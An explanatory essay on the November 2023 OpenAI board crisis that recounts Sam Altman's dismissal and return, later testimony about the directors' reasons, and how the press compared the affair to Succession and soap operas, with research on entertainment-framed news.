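# The OpenAI boardroom crisis of November 2023 as a "Succession" soap opera

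## What happened in the five days, and what is known of the reasons

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By 22 November he was set to return, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were giving up their seats. Journalists and people online compared the events to television drama, above all to *Succession*, an HBO series (2018 to May 2023) about a media owner's children competing to take over his company. How well the comparison fits depends on who held power at OpenAI and why the directors used theirs as they did. OpenAI's structure was already public in 2023, but the directors' reasons were not, and much of what is now known about them comes from sworn testimony given in 2025 and 2026.

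### Who controlled OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In 2019 OpenAI added a commercial company that could raise money from investors. Microsoft became the biggest investor and had pledged as much as $13 billion by November 2023, according to a Financial Times report carried in The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The nonprofit's board still governed everything OpenAI did, and Microsoft had no seat on it.

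Directors of an ordinary company look after its shareholders, but OpenAI's nonprofit board owed its duty to the mission. In announcing the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) called this the board's "fundamental governance responsibility" and said that the independent directors held no equity in the company. Those directors helped make a decision that could wipe out billions of dollars. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, later explained the general principle to a jury as a paid expert witness. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he testified that a nonprofit has no owners and that its board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission.

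The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president and the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist). The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Three more directors had left earlier in 2023, and nobody had replaced them. The bylaws let a majority remove a director without warning or a formal meeting. Sutskever and the three independent directors, a majority of four, voted to dismiss Altman.

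### Three chief executives in five days

Altman learned of his dismissal on a video call on Friday 17 November, minutes before it took effect. The board wrote in its public statement that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities", but it gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman was removed as chair of the board but was supposed to keep his job. He resigned within hours, telling staff in a note, "Based on today's news, I quit" (Fortune, 2023). Three senior researchers also left.

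By Saturday investors, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, were working to bring Altman back. Thrive had been about to lead a share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. On Sunday 19 November Altman came to the company's headquarters to negotiate. Murati, whom the board had appointed two days earlier, wanted to rehire him. The directors refused and that night replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch.

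Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. He said their colleagues were welcome to join them, which gave OpenAI's employees somewhere to go if they left. He also said he would not oppose Altman's return to OpenAI. As Nadella pointed out, Microsoft stood to benefit either way.

In a letter to the directors on Monday 20 November, OpenAI staff wrote that the board "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" and had "never provided any written evidence" for its allegations. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reproduces both passages. The signatories threatened to join Microsoft "imminently" unless all the directors resigned and the board appointed two new lead independent directors and reinstated Altman and Brockman.

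The number of signatures rose throughout Monday. The journalist Kara Swisher posted the first figure, 505 out of 700 employees, though Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) put the total staff at about 770. McKay's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* recorded more than 650 signatures at 11:45 a.m., more than 700 at 2:11 p.m. and more than 737 at 6:58 p.m., without giving a time zone. By the end of the day, the Financial Times reported 747 out of 770, or 97 per cent. Staff had pressed Sutskever all weekend to change sides. He and Murati both signed, and he apologised on social media for having voted for the dismissal on Friday.

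Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* quotes the signatories' complaint that the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever has since confirmed the substance under oath. The executives had argued that OpenAI would collapse without Altman and that a collapse would betray the mission, and Toner replied that it would not. The remark would be very hard to defend if the directors owed their duty to shareholders, but under OpenAI's unusual structure they owed it to humanity at large, which makes the remark at least arguable. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which it would be true, but that it was "definitely" not true in November 2023.

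At first the directors were willing to test whether employees would really quit, while investors looked into legal action. Late on Tuesday 21 November in California (already Wednesday on the East Coast), OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, would chair a new board with the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman agreed to an inquiry into the affair. A week later, in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Taylor confirmed the arrangement to staff and announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. Altman also wrote that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

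### What the public heard that week

Apart from the board's one sentence, the fullest official explanation came from Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, who had not taken part in the decision. On Saturday 18 November he wrote to staff that the announcement "took us all by surprise" and that executives had since questioned the board about it. His memo, published in full in Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023), said that the decision was "not made in response to malfeasance" or to anything in the company's "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". He called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". When Shear took over, he also denied that the board had dismissed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety.

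Sutskever had left a different impression at a staff meeting, where he defended the dismissal as a step towards AGI that would serve everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reported that some employees took this to mean the board thought OpenAI was moving too fast. According to Fortune (2023), anonymous sources similarly told Bloomberg that Altman and Sutskever had clashed over how quickly to commercialise AI and how to limit harm to the public. The directors added nothing. Company executives denied that the dismissal came from a battle over the future of AI, but nobody would describe the falling-out that was offered as the other explanation.

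### What came out later

OpenAI's own inquiry reported first. Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it in December 2023, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. They found that the board had not removed Altman over "product safety or security", nor over how fast OpenAI was developing its technology, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners. They attributed it to "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust". They concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but in haste, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

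WilmerHale also concluded that the statement of 17 November accurately recounted the board's reasons. This finding means that the directors honestly believed Altman had not been candid with them, but the summary does not settle whether he had been. OpenAI released no full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted, so outsiders cannot see which incidents the lawyers examined or what they concluded about them.

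In May 2024, Toner said Altman had not told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT, had not disclosed that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and had given directors "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes". She also said two executives had told the board about "psychological abuse" by Altman and backed up their complaints with screenshots. Shivon Zilis, who was a director when ChatGPT came out, gave some support to Toner's account of the release, testifying in 2026 that the board "voiced extreme concern" that it happened "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis is hardly a neutral witness, since she works for one of Elon Musk's companies and has four children with him, and Musk was suing OpenAI.

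In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey published an account based on interviews with insiders. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of that account, the directors came to distrust Altman but could not persuade executives and employees that he should go. In one episode from the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a safety panel OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4, then the company's most advanced model. Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one.

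The most detailed evidence comes from Sutskever. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company in 2024, claiming that it had abandoned its charitable purpose, and his lawyers questioned Sutskever for a full day on 1 October 2025. *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* contains large parts of the session. Before the dismissal, Sutskever had written a 52-page memo at the request of the independent directors. It began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever thought Altman should be fired. He testified that he had considered this for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until departures from the board left a majority "not obviously friendly with Sam". He sent the memo as a disappearing email, and only to the independent directors, because he expected that Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear"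 if he heard of the discussions.

OpenAI's lawyer then challenged the memo's sourcing. Most of its screenshots, perhaps all, had come from Murati. Sutskever had also repeated her account of why Altman left Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman once ran. Murati had heard it from Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He had not spoken to several other people whose experiences he described, either. "It didn't occur to me", he said. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had expected the staff not "to feel strongly either way".

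According to the transcript, the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, on the weekend after the dismissal. Anthropic's leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever opposed the merger. He remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all, and said the talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. This is one man's recollection, but it suggests that the directors were willing to take drastic steps to avoid taking Altman back.

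In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the memos at greater length in the New Yorker. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quoted their phrase "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". According to Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*, they drew on more than 100 interviews and on seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents that Sutskever had compiled. (Sutskever wrote a separate memo about Brockman, which may be why the page count is higher than 52.) Dario Amodei, once OpenAI's head of research, had also kept notes and concluded that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". Amodei had left well before 2023, however, and now runs Anthropic.

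Musk's case went to trial in Oakland a few weeks later. Toner told the jury by video that there was "no one single cause", only a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's "honesty and candor" and "his resistance of board oversight". Sutskever confirmed that he had written the memo, and said he had signed the staff letter to try to save the company. Altman denied the charge. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson", he testified, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026).

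Murati's evidence is the hardest to fit into a story with two sides, because she supplied much of the material against Altman and also signed the letter demanding his return. She testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and the next person "completely the opposite", and that he had at times deceived her. Yet she had wanted him to stay, and had pressed the directors for a better justification than they gave her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She said the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

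None of this led to a ruling on Altman's honesty. Semafor's *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that on 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted that finding before anyone had weighed the merits of the case.

### How far safety was at issue

The people who removed Altman cite distrust as the reason in every account they have given, and WilmerHale agreed that this was their reason. Lightcap and WilmerHale ruled out safety as a cause, but Toner and McCauley bring it up whenever they explain what they distrusted.

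The disagreement is partly about what counts as a safety concern. In their accounts, the directors complain that Altman misinformed people about safety checks. None says that the board dismissed him because a particular product was too dangerous to release. WilmerHale could describe such a complaint as a loss of trust and truthfully report that "product safety" was not the cause. But a director who depends on the chief executive to learn whether the checks took place would see little difference between the two. McCauley told the court that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", at a time when she believed the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

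The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a model that OpenAI announced on 6 November 2023, shows how the two overlap and how weak the evidence can be. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about a review by the company's deployment safety board. At the trial, Musk's lawyer went further and asserted that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely said that none was needed. The lawyer asked Schizer to assume that this was true, and Schizer answered that no board could accept such conduct even if the model later proved safe. But Sutskever said in his deposition that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. He also did not know whether Altman had been for or against it, though in 2023 he had thought he did.

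## How the crisis was compared to television, and how well the comparison fits

Within about a day of the dismissal in November 2023, some journalists were comparing the events to television. Journalists had many events to report, but only one sentence from the board and a few denials. The public did not yet know about Sutskever's memo, and the sworn testimony was almost two years away.

### Who compared it to what

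Fortune's technology editor, Oreskovic (2023), made the comparison early. In *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup*, he told readers who felt dizzy that the story had "more twists and plot changes than a season of HBO's Succession". Fortune published the article on Saturday 18 November, the day after the dismissal, but Oreskovic was still adding news on Sunday and may have written the line then.

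Over the next few days the comparison became common. An opinion piece in The Daily Beast, *OpenAI's Palace Intrigue Might Break Big Tech's Hot New Toy*, argued that the affair was "more than just Succession: AI Edition", as if readers would already have thought of the show. A commentator in The Conversation saw "an epic backstabbing scene worthy of the HBO drama Succession". Vice's *Everything You Need to Know About the Ridiculously Chaotic 'Coup'* called it "a Succession-like drama". Kevin Roose's explainer for the New York Times, reposted on a blog as *The Chaos at OpenAI*, opens by saying that the events "would have seemed a little over-the-top" as an episode of Succession or the plot of a science fiction film. In December, Bajekal (2023), writing with Billy Perrigo in TIME's *CEO of the Year 2023*, said the manoeuvring "made the corporate dramas of Succession seem staid".

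Most of these writers used Succession to convey how eventful the crisis was. They said that reality had matched or outdone the show, but did not work out who at OpenAI resembled which character or whether the two struggles were about the same thing.

Katie Baker developed the comparison further in The Ringer's *OpenAI Tried to Fire Sam Altman. It Only Made Him More Powerful*, published on 22 November. Altman's return reminded her of a scene in which Tom Wambsgans, the son-in-law in Succession, tells Kendall Roy, the would-be heir, that he has often seen Kendall lose but has never seen Kendall's father, Logan, lose. On that reading, Altman is Logan, the old patriarch whom nobody can remove. Baker also thought that Larry Summers, one of the new directors, would have made a fine character on Silicon Valley, HBO's satire of technology start-ups.

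But mostly she thought of Survivor, a reality show whose contestants vote one another out, and specifically of episodes in which the voting starts with 24 minutes left, so viewers know more is coming. To make the point, she listed sixteen developments between the stock market's close on Friday and its opening on Monday. In one, Altman posted "I love you all", and people following the story noticed that the initials spelled Ilya, Sutskever's first name.

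Other writers compared the crisis to other programmes. Mathew Ingram, in the Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023), and a writer at GamesBeat were both reminded of the series Silicon Valley. RealClearBooks' *OpenAI, the Complete Story* (2023), a scathing attack on the directors, describes them as fighting Altman and Nadella in an "AI game of thrones". The Basis Point's *Best OpenAI Tweets* highlighted a retelling through Seinfeld. The Startup Breakdown, a newsletter, remarked at the time that people had "widely" compared the drama to "any number of popular HBO shows", and Succession, Silicon Valley and Game of Thrones are all HBO series.

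People may have compared the crisis to television partly because the news was hard to explain. The newsletter writer Max Read, in *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama*, observed that people in the AI industry saw Altman's dismissal as a turning point in history, while to many others "OpenAI has fired Sam Altman" meant almost nothing. Baker noticed that the people who know a story best are sometimes the most eager to explain it through "shared fiction". With a comparison to television, a reader who had never heard of Sutskever could still grasp what kind of story it was.

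### Altman's "soap opera"

"Soap opera", the vaguest label, has lasted longest. On 20 November, eDiscovery Today (2023), a trade blog about electronic evidence in legal cases, declared "the OpenAI soap opera" better than anything on TV. In 2026 the blog announced that the soap opera was "back" when it covered the New Yorker's investigation of Altman (*Sam Altman May Control Our Future. Ruh-Roh!*).

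*Soap 'n' AI* (Dale, 2024), a column on the language-technology industry, said that Altman "himself likened" the coup to a soap opera. Dale probably meant a remark Altman made at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, where Brad Stone of Bloomberg interviewed him. *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was 'wild'* (Pringle, 2024) reported that Altman answered some questions about the five-day crisis, then objected to more, asking whether Stone really wanted to spend the audience's time on "the soap opera rather than like what AGI" was going to do. GZERO Media's *Different views* also reported that he balked at discussing the "soap opera" any further.

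"Likened" slightly overstates what Altman did, because he was repeating a label that was already two months old to deflect questions. Stone was asking why the board had dismissed Altman and how he had come back, and the phrase made that sound like gossip. He did discuss OpenAI's governance in the same interview, but Altman said any review of the structure should wait until the company had a full board.

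### Was it a meme?

Strictly, a meme is a joke, image or phrase that people copy and alter as they pass it on. The best record of that week's memes is *Firing of Sam Altman from OpenAI*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Know Your Meme, last updated on 22 November 2023. Of the jokes for which the entry gives like counts, the most popular showed men lying awake because they were "monitoring the situation" at OpenAI, and had more than 6,000 likes after three days. Another user wrote that in retrospect he should have worried about OpenAI's governance structure, and attached a mystical diagram too intricate to follow. His post drew over 2,000 likes in less than a day. Others joked about how well Nadella had done out of the weekend, or that now Altman had lost his job, everyone else would definitely lose theirs. By comparison, Altman's own farewell post had over 98,000 likes in three days.

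The text of the entry lists no Succession meme. Neither does *Sam Altman memes*, Huggins's round-up for the Daily Dot, although several of the jokes it includes use television. On 18 November, three days before OpenAI announced Altman's return, one user posted a long clip from Entourage in which a rehired character comes back to the office with a paintball gun, and labelled it as footage of Altman's return. Another used a scene from The Office, and a third called the affair the Game of Thrones of the tech industry. Mike Bird posted an altered version of the famous series of photographs from which Soviet censors removed Stalin's colleagues one by one, in which Stalin himself disappears.

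The Succession comparison seems to have spread mainly through articles and newsletters, as a figure of speech. The evidence is thin, because Know Your Meme's editors were still evaluating the entry, its text does not describe most of the 40 images in its gallery, and some users surely made Succession jokes that nobody collected. People online did use television in their jokes, but they tended to pick scenes that worked without explanation, such as a man striding back into his office.

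The soap opera label turned up in ordinary conversation. In a forum thread called *Why all the coverage of OpenAI's management shenanigans?*, one user complained about a "stupid nerd soap opera". Another replied that he had never seen a story like it, probably because no other company "was set up with such a weird structure".

The nearest thing to a true meme came from OpenAI's own staff. Early on 20 November, employees began posting the identical sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Baker then saw a stranger joke that if he posted the line too, he might slip unnoticed into a seven-figure job at Microsoft. The phrase was copied and altered as the definition requires, and the people who started it were taking part in the dispute.

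### What the articles went on to explain

Some articles compared the crisis to a soap opera only briefly and were mostly about governance. *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, uses "Soap Opera" only in its title and argues that "a nonprofit was defanged by a conspiracy of extremely rich people". *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, a WIRED article that Imperial College London reposted, mentions "five days of high-stakes soap opera" in its opening lines and then turns to whether AI companies can regulate themselves.

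The table compares six articles. All six make some comparison to television, and they were not chosen at random, so they are examples rather than a representative sample.

| Article | Date (2023) | Comparison | Explains the nonprofit board's control? | Treats safety as a possible cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oreskovic, Fortune | 18 November, with later updates | Succession | No | No; safety comes up only in Lightcap's memo ruling it out |
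| The Daily Beast | About 20 November | "More than just" Succession | Partly | Yes, through Sutskever's ethical worries |
| *The Chaos at OpenAI* (Roose) | About 21 November | Succession, science fiction | Yes | Yes |
| The Ringer | 22 November | Succession, Silicon Valley, Survivor | Yes, briefly | Yes, as one theory among several |
| CJR | 30 November | Silicon Valley | Yes, at length | Yes, at length |
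| Scientific American | 29 November or later | Soap opera, in the title | Yes | Only indirectly; it blames a conflict between the nonprofit and commercial sides |

Of the six articles, only Oreskovic's leaves out the board's control. It is also the earliest and the only one written as a running list of updates, and that format may explain the omission just as well as the comparison to Succession does. Roose made the same comparison but went on to explain how the nonprofit board could dismiss Altman without giving reasons.

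Some of the writers who did discuss safety were more confident than later evidence supports. Roose and The Daily Beast both wrote that Sutskever led the move against Altman because he feared that Altman was putting growth first. The Conversation's commentator repeated reports that Sutskever had persuaded the three independent directors to act. In his deposition, Sutskever said that those directors had asked him for the memo, which was mainly about dishonesty. The press cast Sutskever as the traitor, with Roose describing "a star C.E.O., betrayed by his chief scientist," but the independent directors were far more active than that description suggests.

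### How close the likeness is

Succession follows Logan Roy, the ageing founder of the media company Waystar Royco, and the children who hope to replace him. Logan dies in the last season on his way to complete a deal with GoJo, a technology company run by Lukas Matsson. None of the children gets the job. Tom Wambsgans, the husband of Logan's daughter Shiv, becomes chief executive as a figurehead for Matsson. Jesse Armstrong, the show's creator, pointed out in Michigan Public's *We ask the creator of 'Succession' everything you wanted to know* that the children remain secure whatever happens, and that Shiv still has billions of dollars and a famous name.

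The board votes are the closest match. In the first season Kendall calls a vote of no confidence in his father and loses it when his brother Roman fails to back him. In the finale the board approves the sale to GoJo by one vote because Shiv changes sides. The numbers mattered at OpenAI too, where Sutskever waited until departures from the board made a majority possible. Three days after Altman's dismissal he publicly regretted his part in it, but by then the vote was over, whereas Roman and Shiv each change the result of theirs. Logan also survives his vote and dismisses the people who opposed him, while Altman lost his, yet three of the four people who had voted against him were off the board within a week.

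Microsoft resembles GoJo as an outside company with a lot of leverage, but it never bought OpenAI and ended the crisis with a nonvoting board observer. The merger with Anthropic that the directors discussed would have been closer to the GoJo plot, because Anthropic's leaders would have taken charge.

The show was also fresh in people's minds, having ended just under six months earlier. Some of the likeness business reporters saw was by design, because the show's writers had studied business news. Armstrong said he wanted events in the series to feel as though you could read them in the Wall Street Journal or the Financial Times, and he borrowed from the struggles over Sumner Redstone's media companies.

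Armstrong also doubted that anyone would care about the Roys if they ran a wallpaper factory. He said their influence through the media made them fascinating, and in the final season their news channel is in a position to affect a presidential election. His remark applies to OpenAI too, though writers who compared the crisis to his show seldom pursued it. Roose made a similar case for paying attention to OpenAI, arguing that corporate infighting is nothing new but that this company was trying to build machines more powerful than people.

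The comparison is weakest on what the fight was about. The Roy children want their father's job, but none of the directors who removed Altman tried to take his, and the independent directors held no shares whose value depended on the outcome. Elon Musk, who was on bad terms with Altman, posted that weekend that Sutskever "has a good moral compass and does not seek power". Murati fits the plot even less well, because she got the top job and within two days was using it to try to bring Altman back.

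Money mattered mostly to people outside the boardroom. Altman had no direct stake in OpenAI, as The Daily Beast noted, but many of his employees did. At Davos he said that a mass resignation "would have torched everyone's equity", which for many of them was most of their wealth, and he took their willingness to risk it as a sign of commitment to the mission. Employees committed to the mission could also have wanted Altman back for financial reasons, because his dismissal had endangered the planned share sale. Microsoft had also reduced the risk of leaving by offering to match their pay.

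The two stories also differ in how the outcome was decided. In Succession, the last board meeting decides who gets the company, and Waystar's employees have no say. At OpenAI, investors had no vote, and the directors reversed their decision to fire Altman after nearly all the staff threatened to quit. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs. "The board did have all of the power there", Altman said at Davos, and formally it did. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, interrupted him to credit the employees with his return. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who warns about the dangers of AI, was blunter in the WIRED article: "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad".

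Even people who agreed on the facts would have matched Altman to different characters. Baker saw him as Logan, stronger for having survived. In the Scientific American piece, he answers to the investors who put him back in power, which would make him Tom and Nadella Matsson. Ingram thought Altman's victory was incomplete because he and Brockman had lost their board seats. Altman regained his in March 2024, which fits Logan better than Tom.

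## Whether the entertainment framing hid the governance and safety questions

Some people complained about the spectacle before the crisis was over. In *A tale of two camps*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi (2023) suggested that people should care less about "hysteria over individuals" and more about developing AI responsibly. Goudarzi quoted the AI scientist Nasrin Mostafazadeh, who told people to stop following the "shenanigans blow by blow" and rewatch The Imitation Game, a film about the mathematician Alan Turing. In 2026 Andy Lee Roth criticized coverage of Musk's lawsuit on similar grounds, writing in an op-ed for the news site Truthout that the media treat AI as "a contest of elites" (listed in the blog post *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake*, 2026).

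Applied to the five days, the complaint amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. Journalists and commentators widely told the crisis as a show.
2. People who tell a story that way concentrate on personalities, reversals and winners.
3. The coverage gave less room to governance and safety than it would otherwise have done.
4. The entertainment framing was the reason, and not something else.

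Nobody has measured whether governance and safety lost room, so the argument remains unproven even if everything else in it is right.

### What the coverage could have hidden

Long before November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive against the wishes of investors and staff. Altman had promoted this as a safeguard, telling Bloomberg in June 2023, "The board can fire me, I think that's important". When the directors used that power in November, they could not keep him out of the job.

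It was less clear how fully such a board should explain its decisions to the public. Directors who answer to shareholders can explain themselves to them, privately if necessary. OpenAI's directors, who acted on behalf of humanity, gave the public a one-sentence explanation. Writing in Fortune ten days after the dismissal, Ann Skeet (2023) defended the directors' right to act but noted that outsiders did not yet know how Altman had supposedly misled them.

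The crisis also raised the question of who checks a company that says its own product could be dangerous. The Advisor Perspectives column *OpenAI Exposes the Clash of Governing Money and Mission* (2023) doubted that the new board, "or any board structure for that matter", could oversee Altman and his devoted, highly paid employees.

### Heroes and winners

Comparisons to television were common, but nobody has counted them. The GDELT Project's *Tracking Media Coverage Of OpenAI On TV News Over The Past Year* shows that Altman's removal produced the year's largest burst of cable news about him or his company, but its figures don't show how the channels told the story.

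A show needs characters and a finale almost by definition, but there is also some evidence of this from social media. For *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy*, Stanusch and Rogers (2026) collected about 1,900 LinkedIn posts by searching for Altman's name, and 1,700 X posts from people at AI organisations, of which about 280 mentioned Altman or OpenAI. They then read a sample from each site closely. LinkedIn users described Altman as a lone genius, a returning hero and, in one paraphrase, a "Tech Hercules". Stanusch and Rogers call this "techno-hagiography", meaning writing about technology leaders as if they were saints.

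But the same researchers found LinkedIn users discussing corporate governance, regulation and the dangers of AGI. Some people on X did not trust technology companies to regulate themselves, so they demanded that governments step in. These posts show that hero worship and arguments about governance could appear side by side, but the sample is small and leans towards people in or near the industry, so it cannot show what the public saw.

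Zvi Mowshowitz writes a newsletter about AI and is worried about its long-term risks. When Hagey's account appeared in 2025, he expected many readers to conclude mainly that the directors had been hopeless at corporate politics. He agreed that they had been, but added in *OpenAI #12* that "this is not a sporting event". Since the directors were gone and Altman was still in charge, he thought the important question was whether Altman had done things that justified firing him.

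### What such coverage does to an audience

Researchers who study political news call what Mowshowitz disliked the strategic game frame, which is coverage built around who is winning and by what tactics rather than the issue in dispute. In *The Consequences of Strategic News Coverage for Democracy* (2021), Alon Zoizner combined 54 findings from 32 studies, with 38,658 respondents in all. He found that strategic coverage made people more cynical about politics, by 0.32 standard deviations, and reduced their knowledge of the substance by 0.31. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average.) If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.31 means that about 62 per cent of the comparison group knew more than the average person who got strategic coverage. The effect is modest but consistent. People also thought somewhat less of the news items, but Zoizner found no evidence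 that they took less part in politics.

The effect may depend on the audience. *A mixed report* (2012) describes two experiments with 451 people aged 18 to 25. Any kind of news made participants who knew little about politics more inclined to vote, but strategic news also made them more cynical.

The best-known case for entertaining coverage is Matthew Baum's *Sex, Lies, and War* (2002), a study of soft news, meaning entertainment-oriented programmes that sometimes cover politics. Baum compared Americans' viewing habits with how closely they followed several foreign crises and, as a check, other issues, only some of which suited soft news. He found that soft news drew the attention of people who normally ignored politics, because they picked up the news while watching for entertainment. This narrowed the gap in attention between them and everyone else.

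Zoizner and Baum can both be right, because entertainment framing can harm some readers and help others. A story about backstabbing is a loss for readers who would otherwise have read a careful article on nonprofit control, but people who would have read nothing may learn from it that OpenAI had a board and that the board mattered. Max Read thought the bare news of the dismissal meant almost nothing to many people, and a comparison to Succession could have helped those readers. However, Baum measured attention rather than understanding, and neither he nor Zoizner studied news about companies.

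There is less reason to expect this benefit from memes. Another meta-analysis, by Eran Amsalem and Zoizner, covered 76 studies and 442,136 people and found that social media did little to increase political knowledge, as Hendrix (2023) reported. Van Aelst, Gehle and colleagues (2026) found in *News Use, Political Knowledge, and Misperceptions in 18 Countries* that people who got news from social media and messaging apps typically knew less about politics and believed more false claims. People who used traditional news, particularly from public broadcasters, tended to know more. These are associations, and may arise because people who know little about politics prefer social media.

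### Whether governance and safety lost room

No content analysis of the news coverage of the five days seems to exist. Several studies come close, but each misses the crisis or buries it in a larger sample:

- Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, analysed 5,846 articles from 18 popular news sites. They found that coverage of AI rose tenfold in the six months after ChatGPT came out and linked AI more closely with danger. Their sample ends on 31 May 2023, almost six months too early.
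- The researchers behind the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* examined newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, but stopped in September 2023.
- Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, covered January 2022 to September 2024, which includes the crisis, but they did not analyse it separately.

Piper and Pearman used language models to identify the moral of each of nearly 9,000 articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the others to carry a cautionary moral, and words such as "risk", "greed" and "exploitation" stood out. The gap shrank to 5 points once the researchers allowed for the gloomier tone of North American articles. Journalists there were therefore willing to warn readers about AI in general, but the study does not show what they wrote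 about OpenAI's board in one week of November.

To test the charge, a researcher would have to take a large sample of articles from that month and record whether each one explained the nonprofit's control and whether it discussed safety. The researcher could then compare articles that presented the crisis as a show with those that did not. The six articles in the earlier table are no substitute for such a sample, although five of them at least partly explained the board's control.

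If the directors and Altman had parted quietly, OpenAI's structure would probably have received far less attention, because the drama gave people a reason to write about it. The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* made the structure its main subject, and MacLellan (2023), in *3 problems with the new OpenAI board*, examined the company's governance after Altman's return. Trautman and Foster (2025) later examined the dismissal in a law journal article, *Sam Altman, OpenAI, and The Importance of Corporate Governance*. The weakness is the timing, since MacLellan and Skeet both published after the board had lost.

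### What else could explain thin coverage

The simplest alternative explanation is that the directors would not talk. Casey Newton argued in Platformer on the Monday of the crisis that the board's silence had made Altman "the protagonist and hero of this story". Altman and his allies were posting constantly, and reporters had nobody to quote on the other side. Mowshowitz thinks the directors kept quiet largely to protect Murati as their source. He concedes that this doesn't explain why they didn't tell Murati their reasons when they asked her to run the company.

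The board's silence can explain why coverage said little about its motives, but not why an article would fail to mention the nonprofit, since who controlled OpenAI was public information. Toby Ord had a better explanation for that omission. In a post on X on 19 November, he complained that most coverage was treating the dismissal as a case of "a corporate board firing a high-performing CEO at the peak of their success", which he wrote "misunderstands the nature of the board and their legal duties". This was his impression rather than a count of articles. But if he was right, reporters were following an old habit of business journalism and would have made the same mistake without the comparison to "Succession".

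The business habit and the television comparison may have reinforced each other. Waystar Royco is a company with shareholders, and its board votes on a sale that will make people rich. A reader who pictures OpenAI as Waystar will naturally assume that its directors are supposed to protect investors' money. But writers could make the comparison without making this mistake. The Conversation's commentator, a professor of AI whose article Stuff republished, compared the affair to Succession and then explained that a nonprofit controlled the company and that investors' returns were capped. The article also included Ord's complaint.

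Reporters' choice of sources may have mattered too. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined New York Times articles on AI from January to March 2024 and found that 67 per cent of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Only 3.5 per cent of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. If reporters used a similar mix in November 2023, they heard mostly from people who thought about OpenAI as a business.

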